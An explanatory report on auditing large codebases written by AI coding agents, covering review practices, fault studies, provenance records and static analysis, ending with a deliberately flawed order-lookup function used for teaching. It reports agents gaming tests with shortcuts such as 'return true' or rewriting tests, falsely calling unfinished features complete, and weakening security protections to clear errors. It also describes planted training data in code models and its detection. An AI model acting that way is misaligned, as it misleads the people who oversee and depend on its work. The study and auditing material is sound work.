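# Auditing large codebases after AI agents have written them

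## What changes when nobody reads the code as it is written?

A codebase is all the source code of a program or product, together with its tests and the files that turn the code into working software. Large ones run to millions of lines. Since the 1970s, companies have protected them largely by having a second person read each change before it is accepted. AI systems now write much of the new code at some companies, and a few teams no longer read it at all. Anyone who later wants to know whether they can rely on such software needs a retrospective audit, which examines code that already exists and may already be in use.

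Auditors have dealt with unfamiliar code before, because many organizations still run old programs whose authors have retired or died. AI-written code can be just as unfamiliar on the day it goes into use, because no person ever understood it.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop emails customers a link to reset a forgotten password, and the link works for a day. A customer complains that this is too long, and the support staff ask the developers to cut it to an hour. A developer finds the line that sets the limit, changes it, and adds a test that links older than an hour no longer work. She saves her work as a commit, one recorded change to the codebase with its author, date and a short message describing it.

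In most companies, the commit goes through code review before it reaches customers. The developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase, and a colleague compares the old and new lines side by side. The colleague might ask whether the new limit also covers the links that the shop sends by text message. The developer checks, finds that it does not, and fixes that too. The colleague approves, the automatic tests run, and the new version goes out.

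A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode are widely used examples. An agent given the same request can search the codebase for the limit, edit it, write the test, fix whatever breaks and write the commit message. None of these steps requires a person to read the result, though the company may still have a reviewer do so at the end.

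The review helps an auditor who arrives two years later mainly in three ways. Someone other than the author has already checked the change for faults. The discussion about text messages is still attached to the pull request, so the auditor can see why the developer touched that part of the code. Two people also once understood how the links expire, and one of them may still work there.

Without a review, the auditor has only the code, the commit message and the test, all of which may come from the same agent. The code shows that links expire after an hour, but not whether a person chose that limit or the agent guessed it. The test passes, but that is weak evidence that the limit is correct if the agent wrote both the code and the test from the same misunderstanding. The auditor then has to infer the intended behavior from the code and judge the code against that inference.

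Ordinary code review, though, is not especially good at catching bugs. *The End of Code Review*, by the software researcher Martin Monperrus, summarizes several studies of it. Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft review code mainly to catch defects, but that their comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the author intended. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded that reviews do not find deep errors of logic and are valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. McIntosh and colleagues found that the more of a project's code people had reviewed, the fewer defects tended to appear after release, but disciplined teams may simply do more review and make fewer mistakes. If this picture is right, code that nobody reviewed will contain some extra bugs, but the larger loss for an auditor is that people understand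 the code less well.

### AI-written code and unread code

An auditor would want to know what share of a company's code no person has read, but companies seldom publish that number and usually publish the share that AI writes instead.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and LeMagIT promptly covered its coding figures in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The company submitted a revised version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 2. In that version, according to a Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's second-quarter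 figures, reported by The Decoder, were over 80% of production code and eight times the 2024 output. The jump from eight to 45 times in a single quarter is so large that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and neither measures how much of the code a person read.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that this code is subject to engineers' approval. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. But an engineer can be involved in a change without reading the code, for example by telling an agent to try a different approach.

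These figures cover two AI developers, and the rest of the industry is harder to measure. EconoTimes also cites a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That share includes code that AI only helped write, so it isn't directly comparable to Google's figure.

StrongDM, a company that makes software to control who can get into which systems, is an extreme case. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), its chief technology officer wrote that people must not write or review the code of the three-person AI team he helped start in July 2025. Willison (2026), a developer who had seen a demonstration, described it as a team where no human even looks at the code.

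The team first relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy gives the example of "return true", a line that returns true whatever the input and so passes a narrow test without doing the job. If a test is stored in the codebase, an agent can also rewrite it to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would do with the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It also built working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Instead of recording pass or fail, it measures what fraction of all observed runs, across all scenarios, would probably satisfy the user. It calls this measure satisfaction and uses a language model to help judge the runs.

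An auditor of StrongDM's code would therefore have the specifications, which record what people wanted, and the scores, which record how the software behaved in the situations that the scenarios cover. But nobody would have formed a view of the code itself. McCarthy gives no fault rate for the finished software, so it is hard to tell from his account how well this substitute for reading the code works.

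### What developers say they do

Most developers probably work somewhere between Google's arrangement and StrongDM's. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. They recruited 124 through social media posts and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They did not aim for a representative sample, and nearly two thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States. Of 583 submissions, they dropped 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. The survey's percentages are best read as a description of these 203 people.

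Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. A developer may read everything and still feel the backlog growing. That reading may also miss problems, since more than half found large changes, or changes across many files, hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

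Only 21% said that they relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code, though half required additional human review for high-risk changes. Otherwise, the person who instructed the agent may often be the only one who reads the result, without the second reader in the shop example.

Records of what the agents did are scarcer still. Only 20% of respondents (41 of 203) said that they logged or audited agent actions, such as running commands, installing packages or opening files. These actions matter because an agent can delete data or read a password file without changing the code. Respondents who reviewed most or all of the code were not much more careful about approving actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that Wu and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Some tools may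 keep records that their users never think about, so more records may survive than the 20% suggests, but an auditor could not count on this.

### The case for dropping human review

Monperrus argues that human review is no longer necessary for quality control of most changes. He thinks companies should stop trying to keep up with it and have a separate agent check the code that the first agent wrote.

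He argues that agents can now serve each purpose of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. A human reviewer typically reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function involved, for every commit and at any hour. He also argues that having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, and reviewers approve them because the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. Even so, the review queue grows. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. He says the benefit of those hours shrinks as agents catch more defects.

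Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. For everything else, a person would read a summary of what the agents agreed on, and step in when the agents reported uncertainty or the change crossed a set risk threshold.

The point about human reviewers fits what developers told Wu and colleagues about plausible-looking code. But the failings of human reviewers are not evidence that agents review code well. Monperrus ran no experiment, and he lists comparing agents with human reviewers on changes with known defects as future research. He accepts that until this is done, claims in either direction rest on "proxy evidence".

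Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a response to StrongDM, raises a more serious objection. A check is useful because the checker makes different assumptions and different mistakes from the author. If the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, it may miss the same fault in both roles, and adding more tests of the same sort does not fully solve the problem. Monperrus recognizes this risk and proposes using several reviewing agents, possibly built on different models, and specialized models for security. That might work, but he leaves to future research whether models from different families really miss different things.

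More importantly for audits, Stanford Law School's article also argues that code from such a factory may well be better than human code, but when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people will have stopped reading code years earlier. It is also unclear who would be liable: the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product, or the provider of the model.

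Monperrus answers part of this by arguing that agents can explain any file on request, and that their review reports can record which lines they flagged and why, which is more than many human reviewers write down. A complete log of that kind would help an auditor if somebody kept it. An explanation produced on request is more limited, because the agent may not have a record of why the code was written that way. It can describe what the shop's code does with an expired link, but if nobody recorded why the limit is an hour, the agent has to guess, as the auditor would.

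### What an audit may look for

An audit may look for several kinds of faults, which differ partly in how they got there. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the shop's text-message links would be a vulnerability if they never expired, because anyone who found an old one could take over the account. Sabotage is a fault that a person or an AI system introduces on purpose to make software or research fail or mislead. A backdoor is a kind of sabotage in which hidden functionality gives access or privileges to whoever knows the trigger.

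These categories overlap, and the auditor may not be able to tell from the code alone which one applies. A developer who forgot about text messages and a saboteur who left them out on purpose could write the same lines. If colleagues reviewed the change, the auditor can read their discussion and perhaps ask them about it, but otherwise the auditor has to rely on the code and whatever other records the company kept.

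## What faults should an auditor expect in code written by AI agents?

Knowing which faults AI systems tend to leave behind helps an auditor with a million lines to examine decide where to look first. The measurements so far seem to conflict, largely because some researchers examined complete programs, while others had a model write a single function and scanned the result.

### Ten Linux programs, rebuilt by agents

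*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of complete programs. It compares the latest human-written versions of ten standard Linux tools with new versions written by agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. The tools ranged from cat, which prints files, to make, which builds software from source code. The agents could read each tool's manual, but could not see the original code or run the original program.

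The work went through five stages. Agents turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, planned the design, and then wrote the code one feature at a time until the tests passed. A new agent that had written none of the code then compared the program with the manual, and another new agent looked for security faults. A human operator settled questions that the manual left open.

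The security agent read the code for suspicious operations, worked out which inputs would reach them, and ran those inputs under tools that detect memory errors. One of these tools reported more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory in `less`, a program for paging through text. The coding agent then made repairs, and the program was compared with the manual again before the next security audit. The cycle continued for up to 20 rounds, until an audit found nothing of high or medium severity. The smallest programs needed one or two rounds, and `make` needed 14.

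The agents did not always find every instance of a mistake in one audit. One audit of `less` found a place where the program failed to close a file. The next audit found three more, and one two rounds later found another. An auditor who finds one such mistake in agent-written code should probably search for others like it.

Shafique and colleagues then tested both versions of each tool by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for misbehavior. To keep the test independent, they had not let the agents use fuzzing during development. They counted crashes and hangs, and traced each one to a specific bug. The human-written versions had 19 failures (15 crashes and four hangs) in eight of the ten tools. The AI-written versions had five (two crashes and three hangs) in four tools.

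The AI-written code hung slightly less often in total than the human-written code. The study's abstract describes it as more likely to hang, but this is true only as a share of its failures. Both of its crashes came from older libraries that the human-written versions also used. The clearest fault in the AI-written code itself was a slow algorithm in ptx, a program that builds indexes. Ptx could take more than 10 minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

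These are good results, but the agents had spent many rounds looking for the kind of memory errors that fuzzing tends to expose, and many companies probably do much less. Claude may also have learned something about these tools in training, although Shafique and colleagues noticed no similarity between the old and new code.

Fuzzing also does not reveal missing features, which turned out to be a serious problem. The AI-written `less` accepted eleven options that had no effect. They went unnoticed through four audits, with 1,217 of 1,221 tests passing. The AI-written `make` passed all the agents' tests and more than 20 comparisons with the manual, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The gaps appeared only when the researchers used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and fixing them took about another week. The agents' progress reports were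 also unreliable. The agents sometimes described a partly written feature as complete, or wrongly claimed that the plan excused them from a feature.

### Known vulnerabilities in short samples

Studies of isolated functions report worse results. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared each of 507,044 human-written functions from public projects with versions that three AI models wrote from the same description. They checked all of them with static analysis, which examines code automatically without running it. The table gives the share of functions with at least one reported vulnerability.

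| Language | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

The AI-written Python let outside input become part of an operating-system command more often than the human-written functions did. The AI-written Java more often logged sensitive information or contained hardcoded passwords. The models also left many of the functions' inputs unused, a smaller-scale version of the fault in `less`, where some options did nothing.

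The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5-turbo from April 2023 and the other two models are also well behind current ones. Nobody ran the functions, so some of the reports may be false alarms.

Newer models still do badly on a somewhat similar test by Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. As the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes, a model completes 80 short functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, each of which it could write securely or insecurely. The instructions do not mention security, and Veracode checks the results with its own scanner. According to the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models pass 56% of the tasks on average, compared with 55% in the company's first report. The best of the latest models, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

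Pass rates varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which text from one user can run as code in another user's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, in which an attacker's text creates false entries in a program's log. According to Veracode, models do worse on the last two because avoiding these faults requires following data through the program, while a safe database command is a familiar pattern that a model can repeat.

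Veracode's 44% figure comes from tasks that each offer a chance to make a security mistake. Most changes to a codebase don't, so it would be wrong to conclude that 44% of a company's AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode also tested the models on their own, without the agents, tools or human review that might catch a mistake (*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, 2026). And it has an interest in alarming results, since it recommends its own products as part of the remedy. The differences between types of vulnerability are probably more useful to an auditor than the average. They suggest looking early at what a program does with text from outside.

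### Missing access checks

Many known types of vulnerability involve a recognizable piece of bad code. A missing access check is harder to spot, because the auditor has to notice code that isn't there. If an online shop's code didn't check who was asking for an order, customers could still see their own orders and the page would seem to work, but they might also be able to see everyone else's.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found this kind of fault to be the most common in whole applications. The study covered 200 live web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. AI agents searched for faults, and two of the researchers then checked each remaining candidate in the code and on the live site. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them high or critical. About 91% of the applications had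 at least one vulnerability, and 64% had missing or incomplete access checks.

Deng and colleagues also looked at how the faults arose. In 110 cases, an agent had added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. One application checked for a valid key on its new routes but left eleven older ones open. In 50 cases, an agent had put off a security task and never returned to it. One login page let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the agent had left a comment to add the password check later and never added it. Unfinished tasks are relatively easy for an auditor to look for, since the agent often left a comment describing what was missing. In another 100 cases, an agent had weakened a protection to get rid of an error.

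The study had no comparison group of human-written applications, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. The applications came from a collection in which the typical project took about eight days from first to last commit, and people with little programming experience may have made many of them. An experienced team might get better results from the same agents.

### Invented and outdated dependencies

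Most programs depend on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish for reuse. AI models sometimes name a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then publish a harmful one under that name. Churilov (2026) gave almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist.

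These were isolated answers, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will normally get an error and choose something else. So in a codebase that already works, the main worry is an invented name that somebody has since registered. Churilov found that this had happened to about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months, and that at least one of the new packages contained malware. The risk from any one package is small, but a large codebase may use hundreds of packages.

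An outdated package usually works, but it may contain vulnerabilities that a later version has fixed. It is unclear how often agents choose one. Deng and colleagues found supply-chain faults, a category that includes outdated packages, in 28% of their applications, but that figure does not show how many of the packages were simply outdated.

### Tests written by the same agent

A codebase's tests may not reveal these faults, as the experience with less and make suggests, and other studies point the same way. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, researchers had agents write tests for existing code, then broke the code on purpose to see whether the tests would fail. In one case, they replaced the whole body of an email-processing function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed, because it covered only a situation in which zero was the right answer. The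 best models often wrote tests that ran a lot of the code but checked too little about the results.

Mocks can cause a similar problem. A mock stands in for another part of the system, such as a payment service, and gives prepared answers during a test. If those answers are unrealistic, the test may pass even though the real system would fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), which covers 1.2 million commits in 2,168 codebases, found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of 165 samples from real projects, found that giving agents more time and more repair attempts made their tests more likely to run, but did not make the mocks correspondingly more realistic.

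Still, people write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared human and agent tests across more than 200,000 files and found that the agents' checks were about as strong as the human ones. The agents more often covered unusual inputs such as zero or an empty value, but their tests were more likely to give different results from one run to the next. An auditor therefore has no reason to throw out tests because an agent wrote them, but should find out what they check before relying on how many pass.

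### Why a low revert rate proves little

A company that has used agents for a while may be able to offer more reassuring evidence by showing how rarely it has had to revert, or undo, a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

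But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, connects it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. If a change crashed the shop's checkout page, developers might revert it within an hour, but they might never revert one that left text-message links without an expiry, because customers would have no reason to complain. A constant share also means more faults in total when output doubles. He and colleagues treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reverts miss defects and other long-term problems.

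People at the company also had fewer chances to notice faults. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues estimate that a developer at the April 2026 level of AI use made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, or developers may have had more time to fix old ones. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not have the company's bug records.

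## What can surviving records show about where the code came from?

Auditors would like the code's full provenance, meaning the record of which person, agent, model, instruction and build step produced it, but they often have only part of it. Nearly every codebase has a commit history. Some also have labels that name an AI tool, and a few have saved agent sessions or signed records of how the finished program was built.

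### Commit history

Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every commit. An auditor can use the command git blame to find the last commit that changed a line, then read that commit's author, date and message. In the online shop, it would take seconds to find the commit that set the one-hour limit.

The author's name on a Git commit may not identify who wrote the code, because Git takes the name from the settings of the computer that creates the commit and does not check it. If a developer lets an agent work on her laptop, her name may appear on code she has never read. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, points out that git blame shows that a line changed, but not whether a person, an AI or both changed it.

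Some of the history may also be missing. Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one before they merge it, which keeps the final code but loses the steps that led to it. Because git blame shows only the latest change to each line, an auditor may have to look past a commit that only reformatted the file to find the one that determined what a line does.

### The Linux kernel's label for AI help

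An auditor could at least learn from a label in the commit message that an AI tool was involved. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried such labels in 2026 and argued publicly about the results.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. Only a person may add the separate "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code and take full responsibility for it, which includes having reviewed everything the AI wrote. An auditor could therefore learn which tool helped and who took responsibility for the code.

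Few contributors used the label. In July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 labeled commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. In Linux 7.3, 1,884 of 18,533 changes had the label, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. His estimate covers people rather than commits, but it suggests that most AI-assisted changes had no label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. Some feared a backlash against people who use AI.

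When Corbet circulated a proposal to simplify the rule, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting patches, which are proposed changes sent in by email. An auditor would find no label on such a patch, even if the contributor had followed the rule.

The label also didn't help reviewers much when it was present. Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel maintainer, wrote that he had no idea whether or how a contributor had used a language model without the label, and that he still didn't know how when it was there. Another developer in the same discussion asked how much help should count. A model might have written the whole patch in one attempt, or the contributor might have reviewed its work carefully.

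Corbet circulated a proposal from Brauner (2026) to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming the model gives its maker free advertising and adds little useful information. That may be true for someone reviewing a new patch, but the model's name could be the most useful part of the label for an auditor. If a model later turned out to make a particular mistake, the auditor could search for other commits that name it and check those first.

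On October 8, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the label. They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, had argued for this in the 2025 debate covered by LWN, a Linux news site. As of October 16, the maintainers had not yet merged the change to the written rule.

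Reviewers see the cover letter when they need it, but it is not normally part of the commit history, so an auditor would have to find the email in the mailing list's archive and match it to the right commits. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the decision, argues that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. But only about a tenth of changes were labeled, so nobody could reliably tell before the decision either.

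### Guessing from the code itself

If code has no label, an auditor could try a classifier, a program that guesses from the code's style whether an AI wrote it. A classifier learns from samples of known origin, so its error rate applies to the models and kinds of code in those samples. It may do worse on newer models that write differently. Also, neither "human" nor "AI" is the right answer if a developer has rewritten half of an agent's function, or an agent has rewritten half of a developer's.

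Even a fairly accurate classifier may be of little use in a codebase that agents mostly wrote. Suppose that agents wrote 800 of 1,000 functions, and that the classifier recognizes 80% of those but also mislabels 10% of the human-written ones. It would label 660 functions as AI-written, 640 of them correctly. It would label the other 340 as human-written, but agents would have written 160 of these, or nearly half. These error rates are made up, but any classifier that misses many AI-written functions would cause the same problem for an auditor who planned to spend less time on human-written code.

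A correct guess would also leave out most of what the auditor wants to know, such as which model wrote the function and what someone asked it to do.

### Saved agent sessions

A session log can contain the developer's instructions, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the errors it encountered. The agent's software usually creates the log automatically. It is often the best evidence of what a person asked for, but logs tend to be stored apart from the code, and many probably don't survive until an audit. Wu and colleagues found that few of the developers they surveyed kept such records.

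Agent Trace is a proposed format for connecting sessions to lines of code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published it in January 2026 with help from several partners. In Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), each record lists ranges of lines in a file and can mark each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace a line, an auditor would use git blame to find the last commit that changed it, look up the record for that commit, find the range that includes the line, and follow the link.

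This works only if the record is complete, but the format makes the commit, the model and the link to the conversation optional. Cursor's shortest valid example has a version number, an identifier, a time, a file name, a range of lines and the word "ai". An auditor with only that record would learn about as much as they could have learned from a label.

Ordinary work on the code can also break the connection. Developers often rebase their commits, moving them onto a newer version of the codebase, and this gives the commits new identifiers. A record that points to an old identifier may then match nothing. Cursor leaves the makers of individual tools to handle this problem and to decide where to store the records. A record can include a hash, a short string calculated from the lines of code, to track code that moves between files. But the hash stops matching once somebody edits any of those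 lines.

Cursor labeled its January specification version 0.1.0 and a request for comments, so the format may still change. In April, Thoughtworks noted early interest from teams, but an auditor examining code from before 2026 is unlikely to find records in this format.

Several tools already save something similar. One of them, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps its records on the developer's own computer unless she shares them, so they could be lost when she replaces it. Another, *agentdiff*, adds a record to the codebase for each commit, with the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt. It also signs each record so that later changes can be detected. But the signature can't show that the record was complete when it was signed, and the excerpt might leave out the one sentence about text messages. A draft format by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) would record which code an agent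 produced and the session in which it produced it, including the agent's messages, tool use and reasoning.

An auditor who has a full log should give more weight to the commands and their output than to the agent's summary, because Shafique and colleagues found such reports unreliable.

### Signed build records

Customers run a program that a build system makes from the source code, so an auditor needs to know which version of the source went into that program.

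A compiled program can differ from its supposed source, but a signed build record can show which commit it came from. A build service takes a particular commit, fetches the packages it needs and produces the finished file. It then signs a statement that ties the file's hash to the commit, the packages and the build settings. Later, the auditor calculates the hash of the program that customers are using, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature. If the hashes match, the signature is valid and the build service was trustworthy, the auditor knows which commit to examine.

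Two open standards cover such records. The first, in-toto, provides a common format for signed statements about software, each of which identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. The second, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025), describes what a build record should contain and how far to trust it. SLSA's own record format is a kind of in-toto statement, but SLSA only recommends this format, so an auditor may find others.

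SLSA grades builds by how hard they are to tamper with. Build level 1 requires a record of how the program was built, which helps mainly with mistakes and keeping an inventory. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which SLSA describes as weak protection against tampering. Level 3 requires a hardened service and offers strong protection.

None of these levels covers how people or agents wrote the source. Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, therefore added a separate set of levels for writing, reviewing and managing source code. In this set, level 2 focuses on history and provenance, and level 3 on continuous enforcement of technical controls. If a company had met level 3 for two years, an auditor would have some evidence that its rules had applied to every change in that time, though the rules might have been too weak.

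*Build Provenance and Attestations*, a handbook from the consultancy VirtusLab, warns that every entry in a build record is only a claim until someone has evidence for it. An auditor should ask who ran the build service and whether anyone had approved that particular build. Even when a record passes every check and the build matches its source code, that code can still be faulty.

### Tracing a harmful suggestion to its training data

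An auditor may sometimes want to find out why a model suggested harmful code. One possible reason is that somebody planted bad examples in its training code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that looks for those examples. It is designed for code completion models, which suggest the next few lines while a developer types.

CodeTracer needs the harmful suggestion, the code just before it, and all the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset). It doesn't need a record of how each example changed the model, which developers seldom keep. First, a language model describes what makes the suggestion unsafe. A search then finds the 500 training examples with the most similar code. Finally, the language model checks each of the 500 against the description to see whether it is unsafe in the same way.

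In most of the main tests, Gao and colleagues planted 20 bad examples among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted examples across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of vulnerability, while ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%. A trace took less than 50 seconds and cost about 33 cents. CodeTracer rarely flagged a clean example, but there were so many clean examples that false alarms could still add up. In one test it wrongly flagged 40, twice the number of planted examples, so a person would still need to check the results.

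Few auditors could use CodeTracer themselves, because a company that pays for access to a model normally doesn't have its training data. The model's developer would have to do the tracing. Tracing also requires somebody to have recognized a suggestion as harmful and kept the code that led to it. The tests cover only suggestions that came from planted examples, so they don't show whether CodeTracer could tell a planted fault from an ordinary mistake. Gao and colleagues leave coding agents to future work.

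### Five commits and one missing log

An invented history of the online shop shows how these records fit together. In it, the text-message links originally expired after a day, like the emailed ones.

| Commit | What changed | What survives besides the commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer adds emailed reset links that last a day | Pull request discussion |
| 2 | An agent adds text-message links that also last a day | AI label, session log |
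| 3 | An agent moves the code for both kinds of link into one file | AI label, session log |
| 4 | An agent cuts the limit for emailed links to an hour and removes the limit for text-message links | AI label |
| 5 | An agent rewords the email | AI label, session log, signed build record |

An auditor notices that the text-message links never expire. She compares the code before and after each commit and finds that commit 4 removed their time limit. The log for commit 3 includes a successful test of that limit, so she knows it still worked then. She can run the tests from commit 4 and find that none still covered text messages. The build record shows that the program customers now use was built from commit 5, so it contains the fault. She can't tell from that record whether an earlier release contained it too.

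The reason for the change is much harder to recover. The support system still has the complaint that a day was too long, which probably explains the new limit for emails, but it contains nothing about text messages. The developer may have asked the agent to exempt them because they sometimes arrive late. The agent may have removed the limit to get rid of an error, as agents did with other protections in Deng and colleagues' study. The removal may also have been an accident. Without the log, the auditor can't tell which of these happened, or whether the agent opened customer data or ran commands that left no trace in the code.

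The missing log is also weak evidence. The company may delete logs after 90 days, or the developer may have used a tool that doesn't save them.

Complete records would not have shown whether the code was safe. Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it doesn't help much, since AI-written code did better than human-written code in some studies and worse in others. Cursor explicitly excludes judging code quality from Agent Trace. If the missing log were found and showed that the developer had asked for exactly this change, the auditor would know whom to talk to, but anyone who found an old text message could still take over the customer's account.

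## What do static analysis tools find, and what do they miss?

Records can lead an auditor to a suspicious change, but someone still has to examine the code, and static analysis is usually the quickest way to start. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, reports that Snyk's own scanner went through 20 web applications in eight minutes, while comparable AI tools that searched for faults on their own took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. How much an auditor can conclude from such a scan depends on the technique and the kind of fault.

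### From bad patterns to possible values

The simplest technique is to search for code that matches a known bad pattern. A rule might report every use of `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking whether the result fits in the available memory. Such a rule is fast and works even on code that won't compile. But it reports the safe uses of `strcat` along with the dangerous ones, and it can't find a fault that has no recognizable pattern.

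Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. The tool has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm, and it looks for paths from a source to a sink. CodeQL, a widely used tool from GitHub, turns the program into a database and searches it for such paths. The free version of Semgrep, another popular tool, relies more on patterns but can also follow data within a single file.

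A tool that uses abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values. Suppose a program accepts a number from 0 to 100, doubles it, and uses the result as a position in a list. The tool works out that the position lies between 0 and 200 without trying any particular number. If the list has 150 entries, the tool warns that the program may read past the end, but if the list has 300, the tool has proved that this can't happen.

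### Why every tool makes mistakes

Using ranges can also cause false alarms. If a variable is always either −1 or 1, the range from −1 to 1 includes 0, so the tool may warn about a division by zero that can't happen. A more precise tool could avoid this one, but no tool can avoid all mistakes.

No static analysis tool can always tell whether a program will reach a dangerous line of code, so any tool that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If a perfect tool existed, someone could add a dangerous line to the end of any harmless program and run the tool on it. The result would show whether the original program finishes, which contradicts Turing's proof.

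Designers of static analysis tools can choose to report every fault the tool can't rule out, which raises false alarms, or only those it is certain of, which misses some faults. Most tools make both kinds of mistake, because they also take shortcuts to get through millions of lines in a reasonable time. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a small program that stores two values in a table, one from a user and one fixed by the programmer. The program then uses only the fixed value in a system command, which is safe. CodeQL and Semgrep raise an alarm anyway, because they don't track the two entries separately.

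### One function with two faults

The function below shows a customer one of her orders from the online shop. It has ten lines and two serious faults.

```
 1  @app.route("/order")
 2  @login_required
 3  def show_order():
 4      order_id = request.args["id"]
 5      query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id
 6      row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
 7      if row is None:
 8          return "No such order", 404
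 9      page = render_template("order.html", order=row)
10      return page
```

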